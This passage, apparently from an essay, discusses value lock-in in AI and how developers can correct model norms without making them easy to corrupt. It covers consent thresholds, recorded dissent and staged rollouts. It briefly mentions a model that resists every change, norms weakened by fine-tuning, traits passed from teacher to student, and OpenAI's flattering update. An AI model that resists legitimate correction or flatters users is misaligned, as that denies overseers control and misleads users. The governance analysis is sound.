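Because of this danger, the philosopher William MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any values become permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he says this would ideally happen through a "long reflection", a secure period of perhaps many centuries in which people debate how to live. Until then he would keep options open by protecting free speech, encouraging political experiments and preventing any one country from dominating. He admits that, paradoxically, people would have to lock in some institutions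 to prevent a more thorough lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him at length in a critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. Companies, cities and software can outlive any person, but their values change all the time. He thinks MacAskill's fear makes sense only if one power suddenly takes over the world, which he considers unlikely. He also argues that any authority strong enough to restrain competition between societies and arrange a long reflection could itself freeze the world's values.

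The first objection works better against MacAskill than against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who explain how an institution might stop its values from drifting. But their methods require far more control over AI than developers have now. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's norms, and a teacher model can pass unintended traits to its student. Hanson's second objection is stronger, because MacAskill's safeguards need someone to enforce them, and the enforcers will be tempted to protect present values too.

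### What is easy to correct is easy to corrupt

The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside an AI company. If a few employees can remove a bad norm from a model overnight, they can insert one just as fast, on their own or under government orders. Protections can disappear as easily as errors, as when the CFPB withdrew the effects test in 2026 without a vote in Congress. A model that resisted every change would be safe from corruption, but its mistakes would be permanent.

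Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing refusal from resistance. Askell and colleagues observe that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. They want Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure even if Anthropic asks, but not to interfere when people with proper authority stop or correct Claude. This gives some protection against misuse of a finished model, but much less against a company willing to retrain the model until it stops refusing. The main safeguards therefore have to bind the people who do the training.

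One such safeguard is a high threshold for changing norms, such as requiring the consent of several bodies. But a high threshold favours whatever norm is already in force. The Quakers' need for general agreement protected slaveholding for decades, and then protected their ban on it. A high threshold is therefore better suited to protecting the means of correction, such as outside access to the model and the right to complain, than to protecting particular moral views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from "a few endorsed sources", such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

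The threshold can also depend on the kind of change. A company could let a small team restore the previous version of a model immediately, because that is easy to reverse, but require wider agreement to rewrite a norm permanently. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have withdrawn its flattering update within days.

Recording dissent is less of a burden and causes almost no delay. Justice Harlan's dissent in Plessy was on the public record for the 58 years before Brown, whereas Irwin Schatz's letter about Tuskegee sat in a government file. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to promise to at least consult Amanda Askell, the constitution's first-named author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change. Anthropic could still ignore their advice, and a model it trained is hardly independent. The promise would be more useful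 if the company also published their objections, along with those of testers and outside reviewers. A corrupt change would then be harder to make quietly, and later critics of an honest mistake could build on earlier objections.

Developers can also make changes in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes releasing a model to progressively larger groups, and a company could introduce a new norm in the same way while keeping the old version running for comparison. This limits the damage from a mistake or an abuse, provided the company measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group first, but those users liked it, so their approval didn't reveal the problem. Staging also works only while the company can still withdraw the model, so a developer that plans to publish the weights has to finish its trials first.
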